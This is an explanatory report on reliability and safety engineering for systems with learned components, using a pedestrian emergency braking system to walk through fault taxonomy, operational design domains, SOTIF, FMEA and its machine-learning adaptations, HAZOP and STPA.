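# Reliability engineering and the identification of off-nominal failures in systems with AI components

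## What does it mean for a system with an AI component to be reliable?

Reliability engineering studies how dependably a product does its job, and for how long. Safety engineering, a related field, studies whether the product hurts anyone. Both developed around machines in which people had designed every part, such as valves, relays, engines and, later, programs written line by line. Many machines now also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical model to data, such as the object detector in a car or a language model inside business software. A wrong output from a learned component leads to an accident or an outage only through the sensors, controllers and people around it, so engineers in both fields study the whole system as well as the component.

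Reliability is usually defined as the probability that a system performs its required function for a stated time under stated conditions. If T is the time to first failure under those conditions, the reliability over a period t is R(t) = P(T > t). A value of R(t) is meaningful only if the function and the conditions are specified, and both are hard to specify for a system with a learned component.

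### An emergency braking system and its parts

A car's automatic emergency braking is a convenient example for trying these ideas. It is also common. By the end of 2023, twenty carmakers had fitted it to at least 95 percent of their vehicles in the United States, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French translation of a Reuters report. Suppose the system has six parts and only the detector is learned.

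| Part | What it takes in | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the road ahead | An image, ten times a second, to the detector |
| Pedestrian detector | One image | A list of boxes, each with a confidence score, to the tracker |
| Tracker | Boxes from successive images | The estimated position and velocity of each person, to the planner |
| Planner | Tracks and the car's own speed | A warning to the driver and a braking request to the brake controller |
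| Brake controller | The request and the driver's pedal | Pressure at the wheels |
| Driver | The road and the warning | Pressure on the pedal, or nothing |

The driver belongs in the table because the automatic system backs up the driver's braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, defines a compliant system as one that brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver has braked too gently. Fleet Maintenance's *NHTSA finalizes emergency braking rule for cars and light trucks* quotes the definition.

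A published system comes close to this design. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, and presents its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. In SMIRK, a radar first detects an object, and the software divides the distance to it by the closing speed to get the time to collision. When that falls below four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network, which classifies whether the object is a pedestrian. Two further checks look for images unlike the training data and for physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians, before SMIRK applies the brakes. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car travels about 78 metres in four seconds. The six-part system in the table has no radar, so if its detector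 misses a person, the driver is the only later part of the system that can still notice them.

### Fault, error, failure and hazard

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the source of much of the standard vocabulary for failures and their causes. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error, and it stays dormant until it produces one.

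If the detector's training images contained nobody in a wheelchair, that gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When a wheelchair user then crosses the road and the detector returns an empty list, the detector has failed, but for the braking system as a whole the empty list is so far only an error. If the detector finds the person in the next image, a tenth of a second later, the tracker compensates for the missed image and the car brakes correctly. At 70 km/h, the car travels just under two metres during one missed image. During twenty in a row it travels 39 metres, half of the four-second distance, and the system may then fail too. Borg and colleagues included this tolerance in their requirements, which state that in 99 percent of five-image sequences, the detector may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one of the five images.

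A hazard is a system state that, together with some condition in the environment, can lead to a loss. If a car is approaching a person and the system has not requested braking, the car is in a hazardous state, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on how the driver reacts and whether the person steps back. Avižienis and colleagues accordingly distinguish safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences, from reliability, the continuity of correct service.

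Neither reliability nor safety implies the other. The requirements of Borg and colleagues cover only upright pedestrians, so SMIRK is not meant to work for people sitting or lying on the road. A production car with the same requirement could meet it without fail for ten years, and so be entirely reliable by its specification, while remaining a danger to anyone who had fallen over. Conversely, a car whose start-up check wrongly reports a defect on one cold morning in five, and then keeps the parking brake on, is unreliable as transport but harms no one while it is parked.

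Stopping is not always safe. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards in SMIRK. The system may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake for nothing, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as potentially fatal and hardly controllable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it. Reports from the road also describe this hazard. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a news item for American truckers, mentions an investigation, open since May 2023, into 18 complaints of false braking on Freightliner trucks, some of which reportedly came to a complete stop in a travel lane. The complaints establish neither a cause nor a frequency, but they show why making a braking system quicker to brake is not enough to make it safe.

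How safe a system must be is a separate decision. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in the setting where it is used. By this definition, no system is perfectly safe, and the threshold differs between a military aircraft and an airliner.

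### Random and systematic failure

Random failures come from wear or chance, as when a solder joint cracks, a connector corrodes, or a stray particle flips a bit in memory. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but a large population of identical parts fails at a fairly stable rate. Systematic failures come from a mistake or gap in the design and recur whenever the same trigger does. If the planner's code mishandles stationary pedestrians, every car with that code will mishandle them every time, whether the car is new or old.

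A trained network on sound hardware can fail only systematically. Its parameters stay fixed once training ends, so the detector returns the same boxes each time it processes the same image. Parallel processors can round the last digits differently from run to run, but this matters only when a score is right at a threshold. Nothing in the network wears out. A flipped bit can corrupt a parameter, but that is a failure of the memory rather than the network.

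A trained pedestrian detector's errors look random because the images it receives vary by chance. It finds one pedestrian and misses the next for no visible reason, and its testers report a percentage. Let q(x) be the probability that image x turns up in use, and let w(x) be 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The error probability is then the sum of q(x)·w(x) over all images. Training fixes w, so only q varies with where and when people drive. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians by day and 20 percent by night. With the same parameters, it misses 2.9 percent overall if one pedestrian in ten appears at night, and 10.5 percent if half of them do. The percentage therefore depends on both the detector and its surroundings, which complicates any attempt to give a learned component a failure rate of its own.

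Systematic failures also require different defences from random ones. A second pressure sensor guards against a crack in the first, but a second copy of the same network, given the same image, will miss the same person. To prevent systematic failures in ordinary software, engineers specify what each piece of code must do, then review and test the code against that specification. The National Academies committee concludes that these methods are not generally compatible with machine learning, because nobody develops a learned component from a specification. Engineers therefore have no such document to check the detector against, although its failures are systematic too.

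### The operational design domain

The car industry calls the "stated conditions" in the definition of reliability the operational design domain (ODD). This is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, in which a system is meant to work. Borg and colleagues deliberately chose a very narrow ODD for SMIRK: a single-lane rural asphalt road with clear markings, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, clean sensors, and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The safety case was still large. The American standard for new cars covers a far wider range of conditions. Its pedestrian part requires detection in daylight and in darkness and braking at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

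A system's nominal conditions and behaviour are those its engineers designed and tested it for, and all others are off-nominal. For SMIRK, dusk and the presence of a second pedestrian are both off-nominal. The off-nominal element can also be inside the system, such as a camera that delivers its images half a second late in perfect weather.

A system can also meet unfamiliar inputs while staying inside its ODD. A person in a carnival costume on an empty country road on a clear day satisfies every condition in SMIRK's list. The National Academies committee uses the term "open world" for settings like public roads, where a system will meet novel objects even within its intended domain. An ODD is a short text about roads and weather, but the coverage of a training set is much harder to delimit, because every camera image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel.

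SMIRK is a small example of this gap. Its simulator offered eight human figures. Borg and colleagues developed the detector on two men and a woman, and kept others, including the child and the road worker, for later tests. This is a sensible way to check whether the detector copes with unfamiliar people, but the simulator had no girls or female road workers, so no test drawn from it could show how the detector handles them. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, explains the problem more generally. Learning theory offers statistical guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If operation concentrates on a poorly covered region, the error there can be arbitrarily large.

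### How a learned component differs from ordinary software

The planner in the braking system follows rules that an engineer can read, such as requesting braking when the time to collision falls below a certain value. There is no comparable rule for which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, so the training examples take the place of a specification for the learned component. The National Academies committee calls this specification always incomplete, since nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Engineers can still set targets. Borg and colleagues require that SMIRK's detector miss no more than 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. This target limits the share of errors over a population of images but doesn't specify what the detector should return for any particular image, so a network can meet it and still miss the same sort of person every time.

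A learned component can therefore be wrong even when no part is broken. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average error on the training data. It seldom brings that error to zero, and a network that makes no errors on its training data may still make them on new images. A network can also learn to rely on the wrong cue. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The program ran as written and its arithmetic was correct, so checking the code for defects would not have revealed the problem.

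A detector can also assign high confidence to wrong outputs. Engineers can read its score as a probability if the detector is well calibrated, which means that about nine in ten of the boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a pedestrian. But they establish calibration on a sample of data, which does not guarantee that the scores are accurate for images unlike that sample. A broken sensor is often easy to detect because it sends no data or an absurd value. The tracker cannot distinguish the detector's wrong outputs from correct ones using a single image, because a false box with a score of 0.95 has the same form as a true one, and the detector returns the same empty list when it misses a pedestrian as when the road is empty.

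Retraining also makes reliability harder to assess. When engineers correct a line in the planner, they can usually trace which other behaviour the change affects. When they add wheelchair users to the training data and retrain the detector, every parameter may shift, and with them the outputs for cyclists, children and lamp posts. The new version is in effect a new component, so test results for the old one are only indirect evidence about it. As the committee points out, novelties keep arriving in an open world, so developers have to keep collecting data and retraining.

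### Hazards with no fault present

Car engineers have split these problems between two standards. ISO 26262, the established standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448, Safety of the Intended Functionality (SOTIF), from 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as intended but the intended function is inadequate for the situation. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse by drivers but, as Borg and colleagues note, explicitly excludes deliberate attacks.

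Suppose a man in a dark coat crosses the road in front of a car at dusk. The camera works correctly, and the network computes the function it learned in training, but it returns an empty list of detections. The tracker has nothing to track, so the planner issues no warning or braking request, and the brake controller, which is also working correctly, does not brake. If the driver is looking elsewhere, the car hits the man, and a later inspection of every part would find nothing to replace. In the terms of ISO 21448, the detector's weakness at low contrast is a functional insufficiency, and the dusk and the coat are its triggering condition. Developers have to find such conditions, change the function where the risk is unreasonable, and test again. They do this for known hazardous scenarios, and they also have to estimate how likely the car is to meet unknown ones.

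The phrase "no fault" uses "fault" in a narrow sense. Avižienis and colleagues count any cause of an error as a fault, and they treat a service as failed even when it meets a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for. By their definitions, the gap in the training data is a fault. The narrower usage is still useful in practice because it keeps engineers from assuming that a car has no hazards left once every part passes inspection.

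Recent tests suggest that insufficient performance is common in cars on sale. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for its braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles in which the systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. These results do not show that the detector was at fault, because speed and darkness also degrade the camera's images, and speed lengthens the braking distance. Whether performance is insufficient also depends on the requirement, which the industry disputes in this case. Boursorama reports that the carmakers' association has challenged the standard in court, calling it practically impossible to meet with available technology.

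FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* describes a proposal that would set out procedures to verify that an automatic emergency braking system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver. Such a check should catch an unplugged camera, but the warning lamp stays off when a detector misses people in dark coats every evening, because there is no malfunction to detect.

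## How does failure mode and effects analysis work on a learned component?

A car's detector can miss a man in a dark coat without triggering a warning, but engineers can identify that possible failure before the car goes on sale and work out its effects. A common method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team goes through a system part by part, lists the ways each part could fail, and traces how each failure would affect the whole system. The United States military developed the method in the late 1940s, according to *The Best FMEA Templates to Detect and Fix Potential Issues*, a guide by the software vendor ClickUp. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the car industry now commonly works from a 2019 handbook by the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and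 the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA).

### The steps, applied to the pedestrian detector

The team starts with the part's function, meaning what it is supposed to do. The function has to be stated in measurable terms because the team will describe each failure in the same units. For example, the detector in the emergency braking system returns a box around every person on or near the road within a tenth of a second of receiving an image. "Sees pedestrians" would be too vague, because it doesn't define how late or how far off an output must be to count as a failure.

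A failure mode is a way the detector can fall short of that function. For each one, the team records a possible cause, the effect on the car, and any existing control that prevents the failure or would reveal it. The team then rates the row and decides whether to act. Four rows for the detector might look like this, with ratings invented for illustration.

| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on the car | Existing control | Severity × occurrence × detection |
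|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: no box around a person | Few training images of people in dark clothes | The planner requests no braking, and the car may hit the person | The driver | 10 × 4 × 8 = 320 |
| Late: the box arrives half a second after the image | An overloaded processor | At 70 km/h, braking starts about 10 metres further on | The tracker checks the time of each image | 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 |
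| Misplaced: the bottom of the box is too high in the image | A parked car hides the person's legs | The tracker overestimates the distance, and the car brakes too late | The tracker compares the box with earlier ones | 8 × 4 × 6 = 192 |
| False: a box where there is nobody | A life-size figure on a poster | The car brakes for nothing, and the car behind may hit it | The tracker waits for several boxes in a row | 9 × 3 × 7 = 189 |

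Each rating runs from 1 to 10. Ten means the worst consequence for severity and the most frequent failure for occurrence. A higher detection rating means worse detection, so a 10 means that the existing controls will almost certainly miss the problem. Teams also have to agree on when detection takes place. In a design FMEA, it usually refers to tests before release, and the handbook has a separate supplement for what a product can monitor and respond to in use. The ratings above are for a car on the road, so the missed pedestrian gets an 8 for detection because only the driver is left to notice it.

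### The risk priority number

The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number (RPN). Teams usually deal with the highest numbers first, so here they would work on missed pedestrians (320) before misplaced boxes (192).

A well-known flaw in multiplying the ratings is that failures few people would rank equally can get the same RPN. A failure that could kill somebody but is rare and moderately easy to notice might score 10 × 2 × 5 = 100, while a more frequent annoyance might score 5 × 5 × 4 = 100. Multiplication also treats a severity of 10 as twice as bad as a severity of 5, which isn't necessarily true because the ratings are only ranks. Ties are common because the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products. Small disagreements between engineers can also change the RPN considerably, since rating the deadly failure 3 for occurrence instead of 2 raises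 its RPN from 100 to 150.

The AIAG and VDA handbook uses an "action priority" of high, medium or low. Teams look it up in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. This prevents a deadly failure from being ranked low just because the product of its three ratings is low, but someone still has to supply the occurrence rating.

It is hard to assign an occurrence rating to a learned component's failures. A detector's miss rate can differ greatly between day and night, and a single rating for "missed" blends the two. The team can split that worksheet row into day and night, and then by clothing, posture and weather, but each new row needs enough test images to justify its rating.

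The rows are also less independent than they look. Adding a better time check to the tracker improves the row for late boxes and leaves the others roughly unchanged. But if engineers lower the confidence score at which the detector reports a person, it will miss fewer people and report more who are not there. If the occurrence rating for missed pedestrians falls from 4 to 3, that row's score drops to 240. If the rating for false boxes rises from 3 to 5, that row's score climbs from 189 to 315 and becomes the worst in the table. Retraining can change every row at once, so a team should rate the whole table again after retraining the detector.

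### Failure modes when the output is information

The four failure modes in the table came from thinking about what a detector does, but a team that relies on this method alone will miss some. The handbook therefore provides a checklist of seven ways any function can fail. A component may not perform its function at all, or may perform only some of it. The function may also degrade over time, work intermittently, start without a command, exceed its limit, or happen late.

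Campean and colleagues examined how well this checklist works for systems that contain AI, where the output is often information rather than force or heat. They extended it by distinguishing continuous variables from categorical ones. A continuous variable, such as a distance or a brake pressure, can be slightly wrong or far too high. A categorical variable takes one of a fixed set of values and can only be right, wrong or absent, so "exceeding function" and "degraded function" do not apply to it. If the system reports a speed limit of 50 as 80, they classify the error as "partial function". That label is awkward, since a driver who gets the wrong limit has not received part of the right one, but it lets every team classify the error the same way.

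Campean and colleagues also add an eighth category, "early function". Engineers could already assign an early output to one of the other seven, but different teams might choose different ones, and without a prompt they might not think of early outputs. Late outputs are also hard to classify. A delay short enough for the rest of the system to absorb resembles an intermittent function, while a long delay amounts to no function. To decide between the two, engineers would have to think about the effect while still listing failure modes, which can bias their judgement of the effect. Campean and colleagues recommend that the specification state in advance how serious a failure each length of delay represents.

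Campean and colleagues apply the method to a cruise control that reads traffic signs and adjusts the car's speed to the limit. A camera passes images to a learned module, which reports the limit and the distance to the point where it begins. Drivers of cars with such systems had complained of harsh braking after the system read too low a limit, and of missed signs. The analysis first treats the sign reader as a black box with two outputs, a categorical limit and a continuous distance. The module can therefore report the right limit but overstate the distance, or report the wrong limit at the right distance. Processing time is a third measure, because the module has to finish with one image before the next arrives. After listing the black box's failures, a team examines the parts inside it, whose own failures are possible causes of those already listed.

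For the pedestrian detector, this approach splits two rows of the earlier table. The row for misplaced boxes splits by direction, since a box can place a person too far away, so that the car brakes late, or too near, so that it brakes early and perhaps surprises the driver behind. The row for missed pedestrians splits by duration, since the tracker can fill in a gap of one image but not twenty in a row.

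The categories describe how an output is wrong but not what triggered the error. If a detector missed a person in a costume, in a wheelchair or at dusk, each case would appear under "no function". The handbook covers triggers separately as "noise factors", which are outside influences on a part, and the team has to list them from its own knowledge. That list is fairly short for a valve, but compiling it is most of the difficulty in analyzing a detector used on public roads.

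### HAZOP and its guide words

Chemical engineers have a more systematic way to identify possible failures, called hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which dates from the 1970s. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure before adapting it. A team of specialists divides the plant into nodes, each with an operational function, and names the attributes that matter at each node, such as flow. The team then combines every attribute with a short list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "part of", "early" and "other than". Each combination is a deviation from the design, such as "no flow" in a cooling pipe. For each deviation, the team discusses what could cause it, what harm could follow and what would reduce the risk.

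Guide words work on the detector too. If the attribute is its list of boxes, "no" gives the missed pedestrian and "more" gives the false box. "Part of" suggests a box around only someone's upper body, which can make the tracker get the distance wrong. "Other than" suggests a box around the lamp post next to the person, a failure missing from the table above. If the post stands beside the road and the person is stepping into the road, the tracker will report a stationary object at the kerb.

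Qi and colleagues extended HAZOP into a method called HILLS and tried it on an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock. The vehicle's cameras feed YOLO, an object detection network, and the planner uses its output to steer. HILLS has three levels of analysis, and at the system level it is close to ordinary HAZOP. For example, the deviation "no action" on the link between camera and network could cause an erratic trajectory, because the current would push the vehicle off course. One cause is a temporary loss of camera data, which a second, sound-based sensor would mitigate.

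The next level covers the development of the network, with nodes for collecting, labelling and preprocessing data, choosing settings, and deploying the result. Deviations here cannot hurt anyone directly, so Qi and colleagues call their consequences "latent hazards". A "wrong label", for example, leads to low accuracy. They redefined some existing guide words, so that "less" means too little data rather than too little water, and added "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed". The last covers attackers who tamper with training data or inputs, so the analysis also includes security.

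The innermost level covers the network itself. In a network of up to five layers, each layer is a node, while larger networks are divided into blocks. This is the most doubtful part of the method. HAZOP is used to find deviations from the designer's intention, but training determines what each layer computes, so nobody intended a particular function for it. Qi and colleagues' published entries for this level reflect the problem. They include too few layers, an unsuitable pooling setting and a learning rate so high that some units stop responding to any input. Developers make all of these choices during design and training, so the entries could just as well appear at the level above.

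Analysts who work in three separate layers also have to connect their findings. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for guide words that occur at more than one level. If "no localisation" appears at one level and "no action" at another, the team should check for a causal link. A shared word is weak evidence of a shared cause, and they concede that the choice of guide words is subjective, so the approach works only when different experts pick the same ones. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each cause changes the probability of its effects by a stated amount. The probabilities in their diagram are illustrative, and they say that using it in practice remains an open challenge.

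### An FMEA of the development process

Factories use a variant called process FMEA, which engineers apply to the steps that make a product, such as drilling a hole or tightening a bolt, instead of to the product's parts. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck developer Torc, applied this variant to machine learning in *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025). Schmitt explained in Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025) that if the process that produces a model is good, the model should be good too. The analysis therefore doesn't require looking inside the network.

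Schmitt and colleagues use a process with eleven steps. For each step, they list potential failures and match them with practices that machine learning engineers already know. Developers first request data, collect it, ingest it into one store, validate it and preprocess it. They then train a model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it in its new setting, and study feedback from its use.

The failure to detect the man in the dark coat could originate at several of these steps. The request for data may leave out winter evenings, or data collection may be so slow that it misses the season. Schmitt and colleagues propose that requests should specify the season, time of day and weather to cover. During validation, the team may not notice that a dirty lens has blurred a batch of images. Schmitt and colleagues also suggest comparing each sensor's readings with an earlier baseline. When the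 team analyses the model, it may rely on one average score that hides poor results on dark clothing. The remedy is to use a range of measures and study where the errors occur. The test images may come from the same drives as the training images, which makes the detector look better than it is, so the team needs an independently collected set. At deployment, a model that ran in the cloud has to fit the memory and speed of a chip in the car, and its integration with other software can mask its failures.

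Schmitt and colleagues publish all this as a template. It keeps the severity, occurrence and detection ratings and the risk priority number (RPN). Four columns are new or prefilled: the pipeline step, the model's failure mode, its causes in the pipeline and the current best practice. The template also has guide words. At the preprocessing step, "missing" refers to badly handled gaps in the data, "incorrect" to faulty scaling, and "too little" to features that are not informative enough.

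The ready-made rows save time, but some list remedies that do not address the failure. For an incorrect choice of algorithm, the paper lists automatic tuning of settings. Tuning is useful, but it only optimises the algorithm the team has already chosen, so the wrong choice stays in place. In the presentation, Schmitt suggested a better remedy, which is to train two or three kinds of model in the same way and compare them.

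The analogy with a factory is also limited because a pedestrian detector has no equivalent of the drawing that specifies a good brake disc. A process FMEA for brake discs works because an inspector can measure the finished disc against that drawing. Developers of a detector could carry out all eleven steps with care and still produce a network that relies on the wrong cue, such as the painted crossing under most of the pedestrians in its training images. Careful error analysis might expose the problem, but only if somebody had thought to test the detector on people crossing elsewhere.

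*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, addresses two gaps in the original process. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses system-level hazards, and a step for constructing ground truth, meaning the labels or reward signals from which the model learns. The original process began with a request for data, before the team had considered what harm the product could do, and it had no separate step for labelling, even though labelled examples are the closest thing a detector has to a specification. The follow-up also introduces severity, occurrence and detection criteria written for machine learning, because the usual ones had proved ambiguous.

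### Whether the adaptations find more failures

The most useful count of how often engineers misjudge a fault's effects comes from a study of software without any AI focus. In *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, Bombarda and Conti (2025) identified 13 realistic faults in the motor control of an electric bicycle and used a commercial tool to build each into a simulation of the bicycle. The simulated effects contradicted the engineers' expectations for 5 of the 13 faults. This is a small sample from a single product, but it suggests that the "effect" column of an FMEA is less reliable than it looks when people fill it in from memory.

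The same technique suits a learned component, perhaps even better than it suits a motor. Engineers can delete, delay or shift boxes in the detector's output and watch what the tracker and planner do. They can find out what happens when the detector misses a person without knowing why it would. However, they cannot learn from the simulation how often real misses come in runs of twenty.

The evidence for the three adaptations is weaker. Campean and colleagues call their cruise control case a preliminary validation. It shows that the extended list covers failures drivers had already reported, which is easier than finding unreported ones. Qi and colleagues found many hazards for their underwater vehicle, but they did not have a second team analyse the same vehicle with ordinary HAZOP, so it is unclear how much the extra levels contributed. In their 2025 paper, Schmitt and colleagues left a proof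 of concept to future work. The abstract of the 2026 follow-up calls the method "proven" and refers to applications in autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. Applications show that teams can use the template, but not what those teams would have missed without it.

A proper test would have several teams analyze the same system, some with the adapted method and some without, and compare their lists with failures that turn up later in testing or on the road. List length alone would be a poor measure, because a method with more levels and guide words will nearly always produce more rows, many of which may describe the same problem in different words.

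### The objection that FMEA is a hardware technique

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in software safety, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that FMEA is unsuitable for AI-based systems. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, though it appeared as a preprint only in June 2026. It predates the extended taxonomy and the ML FMEA and does not discuss them.

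She first distinguishes random from systematic failure. In her view, FMEA depends on the failure rates that engineers measure for hardware parts. She argues that treating software failures the same way is technically infeasible and distracts from the design problems behind them. Machine learning makes this worse, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She also argues that FMEA looks at defects in single components, so it does not cover failures that emerge from the behaviour of the whole system. To the objection that "software FMEA" exists, she replies that the term typically refers to programmable controllers and similar devices, which sit at a much lower level than most software developers work at.

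The argument about failure rates is weaker than it seems. An FMEA team can record a failure mode, its cause, its effect and a remedy without a failure rate, and only the occurrence rating requires one. Process FMEA deals largely with systematic causes, such as a wrongly set drill that spoils every part until someone corrects it. Bombarda and Conti describe functional FMEA as a standard technique for identifying software failures, and the faults in their study were of that kind. One of Khlaaf's own examples of a hazard is a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its training data did not properly represent those patients. This systematic failure would fit in the ML FMEA's row for incomplete data collection.

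Khlaaf recommends building instead on MIL-STD-882E, the American military's standard for system safety, and scores each hazard by its severity and probability. She says that determining the probability is beyond the scope of her paper and remains an open problem for AI. An engineer who cannot fill in the occurrence column of an FMEA will therefore have the same difficulty with her method.

Her point about whole systems is harder to answer. The AIAG and VDA method can start from the function of an entire product, as Campean and colleagues do with the cruise control. But a team normally considers one failure mode at a time and assumes that everything else works. With six parts and four failure modes each, the braking system gives 24 rows, but there are 240 pairs of failures in different parts and 1,280 combinations of three. No team will discuss them all, and the table offers little help in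 picking out the dangerous ones or in finding cases where two parts both do what they should but together cause harm.

The other weakness is in the first column. A failure mode is a failure to deliver the stated function, so an FMEA can be no better than that statement. Khlaaf stresses that safety engineering has to cover harm from a system that meets its specification. SMIRK's specification, for example, leaves out people lying on the road, so a detector that misses one of them has not failed under it, and a team that follows the procedure strictly has nothing to enter. A thoughtful engineer would ask for a better specification, but the form does not prompt this. For this kind of harm, Khlaaf points to methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and look for control actions that could lead to them, whether or not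 any part has failed.

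## How can an analysis find accidents in which nothing is broken?

STPA, the method Khlaaf points to, comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson argues that accidents come from inadequate control as well as from broken parts. On this view, a system is safe as long as something keeps its behaviour within safe limits. A component failure is one way to lose that control, but it can also be lost when a command arrives at the wrong moment, or when each of two controllers relies on the other to act and neither does. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), as treating safety as a control problem, in which outside disturbances, component failures and abnormal interactions between components can all lead to an accident.

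### Controllers, feedback and process models

A controller is anything that issues commands to keep a process within limits. In the braking example, the process is the car's motion, and the controllers are the driver, the planner and the brake controller. Feedback is the information a controller receives about the process. Each controller uses feedback to maintain a process model, which is its current picture of the situation. The planner's process model consists of the tracks of nearby people and the car's own speed. The driver's consists of her current beliefs about the road and what the car is doing.

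A controller chooses its commands according to its process model, so a good rule can produce a dangerous command if that model doesn't match the road.

The pedestrian detector is part of the feedback path, along with the camera and the tracker. It is not a controller, because it issues no commands. Analysts can therefore begin without knowing why a network makes mistakes. They need to work out which errors in the system's perception of the road would be dangerous, and whether the planner has other information that would reveal them.

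### The four steps

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes STPA in four steps, following the handbook by Leveson and John Thomas. In the first step, analysts list the losses that the people affected want to avoid, and then the hazards that could lead to them. For the braking system, the losses include injury to a pedestrian and injury to someone in this car or the one behind. The two hazards from SMIRK's safety case, failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking for nothing, cover most of these losses. Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the car must not brake hard when its path is clear".

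The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. The diagram can extend well beyond the car. Hong and colleagues include training, human oversight and government regulation among the possible controllers, so an analyst could add the engineers who release new versions of the detector and the regulator that oversees them.

In the third step, analysts look for circumstances in which each command in the diagram would be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action, which might look like this for the planner's braking request.

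| Kind | Unsafe control action | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The planner requests no braking when a person is in the car's path and the driver has not reacted | The car hits the person |
| Given when harmful | The planner requests full braking when the path is clear and another car is close behind | The car behind hits this one |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The planner requests braking when the person is already nearer than the stopping distance | The car hits the person at a lower speed |
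| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner drops the request while the car is still moving towards the person, or holds it after the person has gone | The car hits the person, or stands in a traffic lane |

Every entry contains a "when" or a "while" because the same request can save a life in one situation and cause a crash in another. An analysis that starts from the detector can easily miss the last row, because a detector has no request to drop. The row matters because a car that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs 2.8 seconds to stop from 70 km/h. If the request ends after one second, the car is still travelling at 45 km/h.

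The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could occur. These explanations, called loss scenarios, lead to design changes, and the analysts then repeat the analysis on the new control structure.

### A loss scenario with a wrong process model

Suppose the planner drops its braking request too soon. In this example, whose figures are invented, a woman is crossing the road at 1.5 metres per second and the car is already braking for her. Glare from an oncoming car then makes the detector miss her in five consecutive images. The tracker fills the gap, as designed, by assuming that she keeps walking. In half a second it moves her estimated position 75 centimetres, to just outside the car's path. In fact, she has seen the car and stopped in front of it.

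The planner's process model now contains a person who has left the road, so the planner correctly drops the braking request. The detector finds her again in the next image, but to avoid reporting false boxes, the tracker waits for boxes in three consecutive images before it reports a new person. Braking therefore stops for about three tenths of a second. If the car was travelling at 45 km/h and was 12 metres from her, uninterrupted braking would have stopped it after about 11 metres, but with the interruption it hits her at about 23 km/h.

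An FMEA would include the missed detections, but it would probably list the tracker's gap-filling as the control that makes a short run of misses tolerable, and in this scenario that control contributes to the accident. The remedy is also in the tracker and planner rather than the detector. The tracker could send the planner the time since the detector last detected each person, and the planner could keep braking until the camera confirms that the path is clear. The car would then sometimes brake for longer than it needs to, which would make the other hazard, a collision from behind, more likely.

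The detector's five missed images could be counted as a failure, but other scenarios involve no such error. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a collision avoidance system in which a driver who steps on the brake during automatic braking takes over, and the system stops intervening for that situation. A driver might press the pedal lightly, expecting the car to add whatever force is missing, while the system treats the pedal press as a sign that she is dealing with the danger. The car would then brake too weakly, even though every sensor reading is correct and every part follows its design.

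### Extending the analysis to training and to the network

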